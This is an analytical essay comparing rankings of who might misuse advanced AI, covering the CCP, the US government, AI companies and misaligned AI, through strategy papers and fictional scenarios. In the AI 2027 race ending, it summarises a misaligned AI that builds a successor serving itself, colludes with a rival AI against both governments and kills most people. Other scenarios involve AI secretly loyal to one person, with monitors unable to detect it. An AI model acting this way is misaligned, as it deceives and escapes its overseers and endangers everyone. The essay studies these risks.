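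*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, in the magazine Current Affairs, is the most direct attack on Amodei's ranking of the CCP first. The critic argues that authoritarianism describes how a country treats its own people and doesn't make it a threat to anyone else. Amodei himself concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the CCP's AI. The critic would judge the danger to other countries by how aggressive a government is, and thinks the United States is far worse in that respect. The evidence includes the Vietnam War, the wars after 9/11, the American seizure of Venezuela's president and the threats to take Greenland.

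The critic is right that Amodei's criteria are incomplete. They include a history of repression, which covers conduct at home, but not conduct abroad. Adding conduct abroad would move the United States closer to first place, and perhaps into it.

The best reply is that Amodei is ranking threats to everyone, including the 1.4 billion people who live in China. A permanent AI dictatorship there would be one of the worst outcomes on his list even if it never sent troops abroad. He can also point to China's exports of surveillance technology and the cyberattacks on Taiwan, neither of which the Current Affairs article discusses. And past restraint may be a poor guide to what a government would do with overwhelming power. Amodei's later essay compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines, and China has never had that kind of advantage over its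 rivals. But the United States could soon have it, so this last point is at least as much a reason to worry about the US government.

The reply therefore supports the claim that the CCP is the worst threat to people in China much better than the claim that it's the worst threat to everyone else. Amodei needs the second claim too, because he wants to deny China chips and help democracies outmatch it militarily. The critic warns of a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive steps look aggressive to the other and both end up less safe. Amodei's answer, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is a coalition of democracies that other countries, ideally all of them, would join by meeting its standards. The CCP seems unlikely to find this reassuring, since the standards include giving up AI-powered repression and the coalition would withhold chips until China met them.

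### Mowshowitz's objections

Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about chips but disagrees with much of the ranking. His only comment on AI companies coming fourth, behind the other autocracies, is "Curious." His own test combines who has the most AI geniuses willing to cooperate with them and who has capital, which would put the leading companies near the top. He also suggests that Amodei's position limits what he can say out loud, and perhaps what he lets himself think, which may be true but isn't evidence that the order is wrong.

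Amodei could reply that a company keeps the AI geniuses in its data centre only as long as the government allows it. His worry about the third group is that governments might seize data centres, and the US government could do the same to an American company. That is a strong reason to rank states above companies, provided the government acts before the company is too powerful to coerce.

Mowshowitz also thinks the United States is presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. He and Amodei disagree less here than it seems, because Amodei openly wants the United States and its allies to contain autocracies and to use their own intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade" them from the inside. He expects American power over other countries to grow and considers this legitimate, so long as the United States stays a democracy.

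Mowshowitz's most serious objection is that a democracy might not stay one. He expects human redundancy, the loss of leverage that Stead and Hobbs describe, to undermine the foundations of democracy by default. If so, the difference between Amodei's first and second threats may not last. Amodei would reply that democracies can still change their laws. He proposes banning fully autonomous weapons from domestic use and giving judges or a legal review panel an off switch for those used elsewhere. But he also warns that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a country of geniuses in the years Congress can take to act.

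## National security strategies that put China first

The case for putting the CCP first is older than Amodei's list. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made it in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on superintelligence and national security. *Superintelligence Strategy* followed in 2025, written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Anthropic made a narrower version of the case in May 2026, in *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*.

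None of these documents ranks every actor, so their rankings are implied. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic clearly fear the CCP most. Hendrycks and his co-authors also treat China as a rival, but they warn about any state that tries to dominate the others through AI.

### How a lead in AI would become a military advantage

Aschenbrenner imagines superintelligence as billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night. He thinks they could compress a century of progress in military technology into less than ten years. At that rate, a lead of two or three years in AI would become a lead of 20 to 30 years in weapons, which is roughly the lead he thinks the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq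 lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

Aschenbrenner expects the same kind of advantage to defeat nuclear weapons. Better sensors would find submarines, mouse-sized drones would sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories would turn out thousands of interceptors for each missile that got through. He is more confident of this than Amodei, but the difficulty of finding every submarine at once is a problem for both. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months might be enough if AI starts to improve itself rapidly.

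The Gulf War is good evidence that better weapons can win a battle quickly. It is much weaker evidence of how soon an inventor would field such weapons, because the coalition had already built them and trained its crews to use them. Aschenbrenner accepts that frictions could slow things down, and relies partly on robot factories to overcome them. Better technology also doesn't guarantee control of a country. The United States had far better weapons than the Taliban, who still returned to power in 2021. Aschenbrenner could answer that Washington never cared enough about Afghanistan to commit what victory required, and that robot police could occupy a country more cheaply than soldiers can.

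Anthropic makes the weaker claim that AI could change the balance of power between nations, and doesn't predict conquest. It argues that a government could put a new AI capability into the field "in weeks, not years", and that a lead in AI would spread to chips, biotechnology and materials because AI speeds up research in all of them. Its most concrete example is hacking. Anthropic says that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model as good as Claude Mythos Preview, the CCP could have used it to get further into American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the security flaws.

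### Regime type as a risk factor

Both democracies and autocracies could abuse an advantage like this. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both think that a country's regime type, meaning how it is governed, predicts whether it would.

Anthropic relies on the argument from cooperation, and warns of "automated repression" that no longer depends on human enforcers. It singles out the CCP because the party runs the largest authoritarian state and the only country besides the United States with well-funded companies near the frontier. Anthropic also cites the party's use of AI for censorship, and its use of facial recognition, biometric data and intercepted communications to control Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs. It explicitly ranks the CCP first, though only among regimes and only for one kind of misuse, calling it the regime "most able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarianism".

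Aschenbrenner worries more that a dictatorship could become permanent, because a dictator with obedient robot police and near-perfect lie detectors would have no coup or uprising to fear. He says he doesn't know which values are right, so he wants a system in which people can disagree, experiment and correct their mistakes, and he doesn't base his case on American values being better. He also cites the CCP's record, including its mass detention of Uyghurs, suppression of Hong Kong and threats against Taiwan, but admits he doesn't know how the party would behave abroad if it had superintelligence.

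Regime type predicts repression at home well, because an autocracy already has secret police, repressive laws and a record of using them. It predicts aggression less well, as the Current Affairs critic argued against Amodei. A country's regime type can also change, since automation would mean that an elected president, like an autocrat, no longer depended on reluctant officials and soldiers. Regime type is therefore a good guide to who would misuse AI next year, but a weaker one to who would misuse it once machines have replaced those officials and soldiers.

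### Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear any bid for dominance

Hendrycks and colleagues agree with much of what Aschenbrenner says about military power. They think that a state with a monopoly on superintelligence might build superweapons, and that AI could sustain a totalitarian regime nobody could remove. But they don't rank China first, and their argument would be the same if every great power were a democracy.

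A state that built superintelligence would endanger every other state, either by losing control of the system or by gaining the power to dominate them. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project before it finishes. They could start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers, and they want governments to make it a stable form of deterrence.

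The reasoning in *Superintelligence Strategy* implies that an American bid for dominance is as destabilising as a Chinese one. The paper criticises proposals for a US "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, and in an appendix it rejects Aschenbrenner's call for an American monopoly. It gives China special attention when discussing Taiwan, which makes the advanced chips that American AI depends on and which China might attack. But that discussion advises the United States on how to compete, and doesn't make China the most likely state to seek a monopoly. If the paper's reasoning implies any ranking, the state closest to superintelligence comes first, and in 2026 that is the United States.

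"Superintelligence Strategy" gives little weight to intentions, and I think too little. Britain would also be at the mercy of an America with superintelligence, yet it doesn't plan to sabotage American data centres. Allies tolerate large differences in power when they trust the stronger side, and regime type probably does affect that trust. But America's regime type wouldn't reassure Beijing, and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to predict Beijing's reaction.

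### The policies, and what they say about abuse at home

Aschenbrenner wants American AI companies to guard their secrets far better against Chinese spies and to build their data centres in the United States. In the next chapter, *IV. The Project*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the leading companies will merge, more or less voluntarily, into a project led by the US government. He expects Congress to fund it and allied democracies to take part.

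China is only one of Aschenbrenner's reasons. He also thinks that if private companies built superintelligence, their chief executives might have the power to "literally coup the US government". He adds in a footnote that they wouldn't need their employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of the employees. He spends about a page on this risk. Forethought's researchers described a similar corporate coup a year later.

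He spends a few sentences on abuse by the government itself. He points out that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, and says the Constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders prevent this. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials and hopes that allies would be a further check, but admits that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks would operate. He wants the government in charge "regardless of the Administration". His implied ranking is therefore the CCP first, then company heads, then the US government.

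The bottom of that ranking has a serious problem. Aschenbrenner trusts American generals to refuse illegal orders, but his chapter on China describes a robot army that one political leader could program to obey him perfectly. An American president could have such an army too, and the project would have put the best AI in the world under his command. Senate confirmation would help only while senators could still enforce their decisions.

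Anthropic wants the US government to stop chip smuggling and the renting of chips abroad, punish distillation attacks, and promote American AI in other countries. Distillation means training a model on a better model's answers, and Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It thinks these policies could give democracies a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

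The paper doesn't discuss abuse by the US government or American companies. Anthropic's leadership had considered both, since four months earlier Amodei had ranked democracies second and AI companies fourth on his list of threats. A paper on competition with China doesn't have to cover every danger, but in this one's good scenario a few companies, all American, have far better AI than anyone else. That is close to what Forethought's researchers call exclusive access, and Anthropic recommends policies to bring it about without mentioning the risk.

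Hendrycks and colleagues say little on the subject either. They warn briefly, late in their paper, that governments or the owners of compute could withhold the wealth that AI creates.

### How far behind China is in late 2026

Measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models vary widely. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state newspaper China Daily reported a gap of about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). In December, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, 28% below the 65 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

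China can't have fallen that far in two months. The Chinese entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), says that Artificial Analysis changed its tests in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research, harder reasoning and more questions that developers can't see in advance. On the new tests, the same Kimi model fell from fourth place to twelfth. Qi thinks these tests are fairer because they measure whether a model can do long and difficult work. Conquering a country would take that kind of work, so the new tests are also closer to what the strategists worry about, and the larger gap is probably the better guide.

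Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the gap in time, not the gap in scores. In May Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead. In November *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months. If each year of AI progress were equal to ten years of progress in military technology, nine months would equal seven and a half years, much less than the coalition's lead over Iraq. Anthropic's target of a 12 to 24 month lead would equal 10 to 20 years. A lead of the present size would be decisive only if AI began to improve itself so fast that the gap widened, and Qi suspects that this kind of self-improvement is already helping the Americans extend their lead.

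The gap in compute is larger. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study it cites estimates that the United States could have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. Aschenbrenner expected chips to matter less. In 2024 he thought China had a reasonable chance of making good enough chips in large numbers within a few years, and could then win by building power stations faster.

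Chinese companies have more compute than Huawei's output suggests, because they also smuggle and rent American chips. *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of data from the research firm of that name, puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. Renting was easier than smuggling, because American law restricted chip sales but not remote access. A Chinese company could therefore train its models in a data centre in Southeast Asia.

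The US Commerce Department moved to close this gap on 19 November 2026. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold for significant compute is about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a tiny fraction of what a frontier model needs. Most shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, because buyers might pass them on. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

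This is much of what Anthropic asked for in May, but it is too recent to have affected any model. The department issued it as an interim rule while Donald Trump was preparing for talks with Xi Jinping (Outlook India, *US-China AI Chip War*, 2026), so it may not survive in its present form. If it does, the CCP becomes less likely to get a decisive advantage.

### Ding's reply to Anthropic

About two weeks after Anthropic published its paper, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized it in his newsletter ChinAI. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* challenges seven of the paper's assumptions, the most important of which are about time.

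Ding complains that people in AI governance have been telling him since 2017 that human-level AI is two years away. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and his company now says 2028. Ding's complaint is a fair criticism of false precision, but it is a weak reason to expect slow progress, given how much AI has improved since 2017. One of Ding's readers objected that he hardly considers very rapid improvement.

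Ding's stronger argument is that inventions take a long time to change armies and economies, even after they work. He studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and found that this took decades. Electricity changed armed forces mainly through communications, transport and logistics, and much less through spectacular new weapons. He expects AI to need similar changes in how people work, and gives the example of an OpenAI team that had AI write all of its code and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the results.

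Anthropic has one good counterexample. The makers of the Firefox browser used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in a single month than in all of 2025. Hacking and repairing software don't require factories or new barracks, so a lead in AI could become a lead in cyberattack within weeks. Ding replies that defenders may gain as much as attackers, and that the same episode showed many of Firefox's systems were already fairly secure. His historical account is the better guide to robot armies and weapons production, at least until AI can run the factories.

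Ding also doubts that China would put AI to use faster than the United States. Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and he finds that China lags well behind in sharing technology between civilian industry and the military. If he is right, a Chinese model as good as the best American one would still give China less power than the American model gives the United States. But a security service can use AI to watch dissidents before the rest of the economy adopts it, and the CCP built its surveillance of Xinjiang with systems much weaker than those of 2026. Ding's argument therefore lowers the CCP's rank as a threat to other countries without much affecting its rank as a threat to its own citizens.

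He accepts that AI surveillance is a real concern, but rejects the idea that the world must choose between democratic and authoritarian AI, because American and Chinese systems are too entangled. For example, the American company Perplexity lets its subscribers use a model from China's Moonshot AI. He also quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who compare fears about Chinese technology to the old hope that the internet would spread democracy. They think such technology is unlikely to increase repression in countries whose governments haven't already embraced it. This is a good reply to the idea that Chinese AI would turn democracies into dictatorships, but it doesn't address Anthropic's narrower claim that Chinese exports help existing autocrats stay in power.

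Much of the dispute over chips also depends on timing. Ding warns that export controls encourage China to develop its own chips and to build supply chains that Washington can't reach. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, those drawbacks will appear before most of the benefits. Anthropic answers that Beijing was spending heavily on chips before the controls began and still can't make enough of them. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 can reasonably agree with Ding about the long-term drawbacks and still support the controls.

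### Whether racing creates the danger

The critics' most serious charge is that a race for AI makes both governments more dangerous, because each sees the other's progress as a threat and spends less time on safety, and its leaders gain a reason to demand special powers. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic answer that a close race is the worst case and that a large lead is the way to avoid one. Aschenbrenner thinks that a country two years ahead could stop for six months to make its systems safe without losing its lead, while a country two months ahead could not. Anthropic adds that Chinese companies are less careful, since only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results by 2025.

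Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead would be safer, and points out that chip controls make it harder to cooperate with China on safety. Such a lead also complicates rankings of who might misuse AI, because it would give the United States time to prevent an accident, but a president or chief executive would need the same lead for a takeover. A close race with China makes accidents more likely, but it also means that no one in America would have sole control of superintelligence.

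Aschenbrenner doesn't think negotiation could remove the need for a race. The United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of weapons, so a few hidden ones would have made no difference. He argues that with AI, a country that cheated for a few months might win outright. He would offer China a deal only once America was clearly going to win, when Beijing would have no better option.

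Beijing might attack before that point. Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, and Hendrycks and colleagues reject a bid for monopoly because of this danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that their form of deterrence, unlike a race, would slow both sides down. But this deterrence also threatens military escalation. If both countries protected their AI projects well enough against hackers and saboteurs, only missiles would be left as a deterrent. The tight security that Aschenbrenner recommends could therefore make a crisis more violent.

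The best-supported part of the case against the CCP is how it treats its own people, and even a complete American victory would leave that largely unchanged. Aschenbrenner would guarantee China "noninterference" in its affairs if it accepted limits on its AI, and those affairs would presumably include the party's treatment of its citizens. In Anthropic's good scenario, China gets AI comparable to the American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030. That delay might protect Taiwan or the American power grid, but the party could still use such AI against dissidents in Xinjiang a year or two later.

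## Scenarios that show who ends up in control

Anthropic made its case against the CCP partly through two short scenarios set in 2028. The AI Futures Project, 80,000 Hours and Forethought have also written scenarios, none of which ends with the CCP in control. A scenario implies a ranking because its author has to decide who leads in AI, who wants to seize power and who succeeds. Some of those decisions rest on evidence, such as who owns the chips, but others only serve the plot, and readers can't always tell the difference.

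### Who holds control in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, from 2025 to about 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, the small nonprofit that produced the scenario. In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, which is close to real estimates of China's lag that year.

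In AI 2027, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. By August 2027 it has 10%, while OpenBrain alone has 20% and all American companies together have 70%. The CCP puts most of China's compute into one project and steals an OpenBrain model, Agent-2, but DeepCent progresses only half as fast as OpenBrain, mainly because it has too few chips. These assumptions about compute make a Chinese victory unlikely long before any character considers seizing power.

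In the United States, OpenBrain's leaders are in charge until autumn 2027. Early that year, only about 200 of its researchers, 50 government officials and some Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do. The authors think basically only the executive branch could stop the company, because Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided and too poorly informed. The President considers nationalising OpenBrain, but his advisers from the tech industry talk him out of it.

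In October a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, may be misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers didn't intend. The White House also worries that the company is becoming too powerful, so it sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The White House considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs down when employees protest.

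The committee then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story has a different ending for each result. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue because DeepCent is only two months behind. Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4's interests, and American officials come to depend on the successor's advice. China's AI is also misaligned, and the two systems make a deal at the expense of both governments. The authors think people lose their last plausible chance of control in December 2027. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone, and the President, the chief executive and the CCP all lose power.

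In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, shuts down Agent-4 and builds a system whose reasoning people can read. The President closes the five next-largest American projects and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of compute from 20% to 50%, five times China's. The committee now consists of five to ten tech executives and five to ten officials, including the President. In 2030, AI systems help overthrow the CCP, and most countries join a world government under "obvious US control".

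### Power grabs in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues write that a few members of the enlarged committee "are fantasizing about taking over the world." Each can justify this to himself. An executive might reason that he must act before the President makes the AI loyal to the President personally, while the President can point out that nobody voted for the executive.

Nobody acts on these thoughts, because some committee members have scruples and others fear that their allies or the AI would betray them. Researchers can also read the AI's reasoning, which makes secret loyalties harder to hide. Members can see one another's conversations with the AI, and they have it help both parties equally in the 2028 election, partly on principle and partly because someone might otherwise go to the press.

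The scenario depends on many things going right, and the authors don't claim that the arrangement would last. In an appendix, they consider who would rule afterwards and find it plausible that the committee would hand its power to Congress, but also that it would end democracy. Members who had broken the law to gain power might fear that a more open government would find out. The authors suspect that the real struggle would be over by 2028, before the public knew about it. They consider a military coup the easiest kind of power grab to imagine, but never say whether an executive or the President is more likely to attempt one.

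The two endings seem to imply a ranking with misaligned AI first, a small group of American executives and officials second, and the CCP last. China matters in the story mainly as a reason to hurry, because fear of losing to it motivates both the vote to continue and the merger of the American companies.

The committee's second place is weaker evidence than it looks. The team wrote the race ending by asking what seemed most plausible, but wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control, so some human had to win. The team doesn't recommend this path and says it would take luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles". Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that the values of "one to 10 minds" might direct the future. He meant AI minds, and added that nobody can yet decide what values they will have, so for him the question of which person controls AI matters only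 if someone can control it.

### How the forecasts have changed

Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that the story shows roughly the single most likely course of events. Their median forecasts ranged from 2028 to 2035, and the story always moved faster than some of them expected.

In the story, AI can do all of OpenBrain's coding by March 2027. The team now forecasts a similar milestone, the Automated Coder, when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and moved his co-author Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and said better evidence had made them somewhat more confident.

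These revisions change the dates but not the winners, though a delay of a year or more could change who wins. Congress would have more time to set up oversight before a chief executive could act, and OpenBrain's rivals would have more time to catch up. Armies would have more time to replace soldiers with robots, which would help a president more than a company. The AI Futures Project released another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026.

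### When the chief executive wins

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) is a companion to the first scenario. It keeps OpenBrain and the same pace of progress, but the company's chief executive takes control. In August 2027, shortly before the government sets up its Oversight Committee, he makes the company's AI secretly loyal to him, so the committee relies on an AI that already serves him. A politician close to him wins the 2028 election, and he ends up like a shogun, one of the military rulers who governed Japan in the emperor's name. China keeps a weaker superintelligence and negotiates with him over how to divide Earth and space.

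Kastner explicitly assumes that developers can give AI the goals they intend, that nobody can reliably check what goals it has, that one company and one country are far ahead, and that the chief executive is power-hungry and takes over when he gets the chance. Kastner admits that the first two assumptions are in tension, since it's hard for developers to be sure they've given an AI the right goals if they can't check them.

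The last assumption matters most for a ranking. The scenario assumes that its company head would try to seize power, so it can't be evidence that real company heads would. Kastner leaves readers to decide how dubious the assumption is. The character is more ordinary than it suggests. He founded OpenBrain to cure diseases and, like the chief executive in Davidson's main scenario, acts partly because he distrusts the government.

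The AI Futures Project's staff put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at 2% to 20%, if AI itself doesn't take over. With a 50% chance of AI takeover, the overall figure would be 1% to 10%. The staff gave no comparable estimate for a president or the CCP, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Kastner also calls the story one of a few that seem about equally likely, and the winner in another version could be the head of state in the United States or China.

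A reader of the LessWrong version objected that slightly biased media and slightly worse advice for rivals wouldn't do much to make one man ruler of the world. The reader found the story more plausible on learning that its AI is wildly superhuman at politics, but still objected for weaker systems. This is reasonable, because such a quiet takeover would require an AI that is both secretly loyal and far better at politics than everyone working against it.

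Kastner thinks a sufficiently worried government could prevent all this, and that it would be much easier than preventing misalignment. He also thinks a chief executive is less likely to win if alignment turns out to be hard and the government has to coordinate a slowdown, because officials would be watching the company from the inside. Across the two scenarios, the winner depends on how hard AI is to control. A chief executive has his best chance if control is easy, while either a committee that slows development or the AI itself wins if control is hard.

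### Apex AI and Dr Reeves

In 80,000 Hours' story, executives end up in control without a coup. Apex AI automates its own research in 2029, with competitors only months behind. The US government fears that China will use its industrial base to overtake the United States, so it puts all American AI development under an Oversight Council. Apex gets three of the nine seats, but it supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

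By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox. The merged company would control 60% of the compute behind American AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would wreck the economy and let China overtake the United States, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives have no need to seize the council openly, though they could.

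The story assumes that officials would depend on one supplier for advice and have no independent way to check it. That makes the merger important, because Paradox was the company best placed to notice that Apex's systems were serving Apex's interests. The public doesn't provide a check either, since most people support beating China and get their own advice from Apex or Paradox models.

In the story by Forethought's researchers, Dr Nathan Reeves seizes control although he heads neither a company nor a state. The US government centralises frontier AI in 2030 and gives him very broad authority over the project. He replaces its staff with AI that obeys only him, then begins to fear what the Pentagon will do with his technology. When the President tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves uses the army's robots to take power. The story assumes that his project is so far ahead that no outside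 organisation can detect whom its systems really obey, and that the army deploys them anyway.

Forethought's researchers also tell shorter stories in which a president, a company's chief executive, another head of state and a group of officers each take power. Including Reeves, two of the five winners are heads of state, more than any other kind, but the count isn't evidence of who is most likely to take power because the researchers wrote the stories to illustrate different routes to it.

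*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a less dramatic near-term scenario in which a group pressures, co-opts or infiltrates whichever institution controls access to the best AI. Someone like Reeves would then be the target, and the eventual ruler might hold no position in AI.

| Story | Who ends up in control | Deciding factor | What stopped the others |
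|---|---|---|---|
| Race ending | Misaligned AI systems | The committee keeps using Agent-4 because China is close behind | Officials in both countries trust their AI, and the two systems make a deal |
| Slowdown ending | A committee of American executives and officials | OpenBrain gets 50% of the world's compute and an AI it can control | China has too little compute and a misaligned AI; committee members watch one another |
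| Chief executive | The head of OpenBrain | AI is secretly loyal to him before oversight begins | Rivals' weaker AI can't detect the loyalty, and the President shuts their projects down |
| Apex AI | Executives of Apex and Paradox | Their AI systems advise the government | The president's attempt to block the merger fails, and the public sees little to worry about |
| Dr Reeves | The head of a US government project | Military AI is secretly loyal to him | Outside experts can't detect the loyalty, and generals can't countermand the robots |

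In every story where a person or group wins, the US government at some point centralizes American AI development. Aschenbrenner recommends much the same thing as a defence against China. The stories' agreement is less impressive than it looks, however, because their authors share ideas. Kastner draws heavily on Forethought's report and thanks all three of its authors, while Kokotajlo and colleagues refer readers to the same report for more on power grabs. 80,000 Hours also follows it closely when describing routes to a military coup.

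### Coherence and frequency

Lifland defends writing detailed scenarios in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He accepts that a vague forecast is more likely to be true than a detailed one, but he thinks it's valuable to work out a future in detail and offer specific hypotheses, even when a particular one is unlikely. In *Our first project*, the AI Futures Project likewise prefers working through events step by step to relying on abstractions like doom or utopia. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that their research and tabletop exercises forced them to be more concrete than people usually are in these discussions. They invite critics to write their own branches from wherever they think the story first goes wrong.

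The companion scenario starts from the same company and pace of progress as the slowdown ending, but the chief executive rules alone instead of being one of many committee members. Much of the difference comes from whether he acts before oversight begins and whether anyone can detect what the AI is really trying to do. A government could use this when planning oversight, because a committee might restrain a chief executive if it started in July 2027 but be useless if it started in October.

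Neither story shows how likely such an outcome is. A scenario with ten uncertain steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has only about an 11% chance of coming true. Its winner could still be likely to take power, because the same person could win in many other ways. To compare a chief executive's chances with a president's, someone would have to add up the probabilities of all the ways each could win. A reader convinced by Kastner's story has learned that one route is coherent, but not that it is likelier than routes nobody has written about.

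The authors also defend the scenario by citing their track record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents it as the promised sequel to a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The earlier scenario correctly predicted that models would reason in text before answering, that developers would give them more computing power to do so, that training runs would cost $100 million, and that governments would impose sweeping export controls on AI chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that it also got many things wrong.

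This record is a good reason to take their technical forecasts seriously, but a weaker reason to trust their forecasts about power. Only the prediction about export controls concerns what governments do, and none concerns who seizes control of a government. They consider their forecast through 2026 much better grounded than the later part, which contains almost all of the struggle over who controls the AI. They compare forecasting what happens by October 2027 to predicting the moves of a far better chess player.

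All the stories in the table take place in the United States. One good reason is that American companies have most of the compute, but authors may also find it easier to imagine a plot in the country whose politics they know best. In one of the five scenarios behind *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, imagines Europe gaining ground with smaller, cheaper models while American investment stalls. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though, since 80,000 Hours began in Britain and still set the Apex story in America.

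Because of their setting, the scenarios give an incomplete comparison with China. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe how China's General Secretary nationalises AI research and steals an American model, but they never show him winning or what he does afterwards. A comment below Kastner's scenario asks for six more, including one in which the US president takes over and one with several equally capable companies, but none in which the CCP wins.

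## Studies that name large technology companies and their owners

When critics of the technology industry ask who has power over AI today, most name a few large companies and their owners. They cite contracts, market shares, electricity bills and lobbying campaigns, which readers can check, unlike scenarios about who would win a future struggle for control of AI. But this evidence mostly concerns influence, and it takes further argument to connect that influence to a seizure of power.

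### Whom the critics name

The critics differ in which companies they focus on. *Artificial Power*, AI Now's 2025 landscape report (Brennan, Kak and Myers West), focuses mainly on Microsoft, Amazon and Google. It treats OpenAI and Anthropic largely as businesses that those three finance and supply.

In *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao puts OpenAI first. She compares AI companies to colonial empires, which took resources that weren't theirs, exploited the people they conquered and justified it by the need to beat rival empires. She accepts that the companies don't use comparable violence. In *Decolonizing the Future*, she told Hendrix (2025) that the US government is an empire too, and that it and the companies use each other to grow.

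In *The Antidemocratic Turn of Technology, and How We Turn It Back*, adapted from their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson blame both "authoritarian governments and tech companies" for "foisting their vision on everybody else". They are also among the few critics here who discuss the CCP, and they expect its censorship and AI surveillance to prevent serious dissent in China for a long time.

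Other writers focus on owners rather than companies. *How long can democracy withstand the assault of AI?* (2026) quotes a New York Times essay in which Jennifer Harris cites the economist Gabriel Zucman's estimate that 19 households added $1.8 trillion to their wealth in two years, an average of about $95 billion each. *A Framework for Understanding the Convergence of Geopolitical Fragmentation* (2026) warns of a "neo-feudal equilibrium" in which a tiny class of infrastructure owners holds power.

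None of these studies ranks every actor, but most imply that company owners come first and the US government second, as the owners' partner.

### From computing power to political influence

Brennan and her co-authors describe a loop that starts with computing power. Around 2012, researchers realised that they could greatly improve existing algorithms just by using more data and computing power. The companies that already had both moved quickly to hire the talent. A start-up that wants to train a large model now usually needs a deal with a cloud company, which rents out computing power from its own data centres.

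In the best-known deal, Microsoft gave OpenAI cheap computing. In return, OpenAI promised to spend billions on Microsoft's cloud and to share its future revenue. By June 2025 the deal was no longer exclusive, but Microsoft was still entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI was spending more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's services. Anthropic had its own deals with Amazon and Google.

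This dependence brings in money whichever chatbot people prefer, because somebody has to pay for the computing behind every answer. The large companies also own the products in which many people first encounter AI. Google can put its Gemini model into a search engine that a US court ruled an illegal monopoly in 2024, and Microsoft can add its Copilot assistant to software that offices already use.

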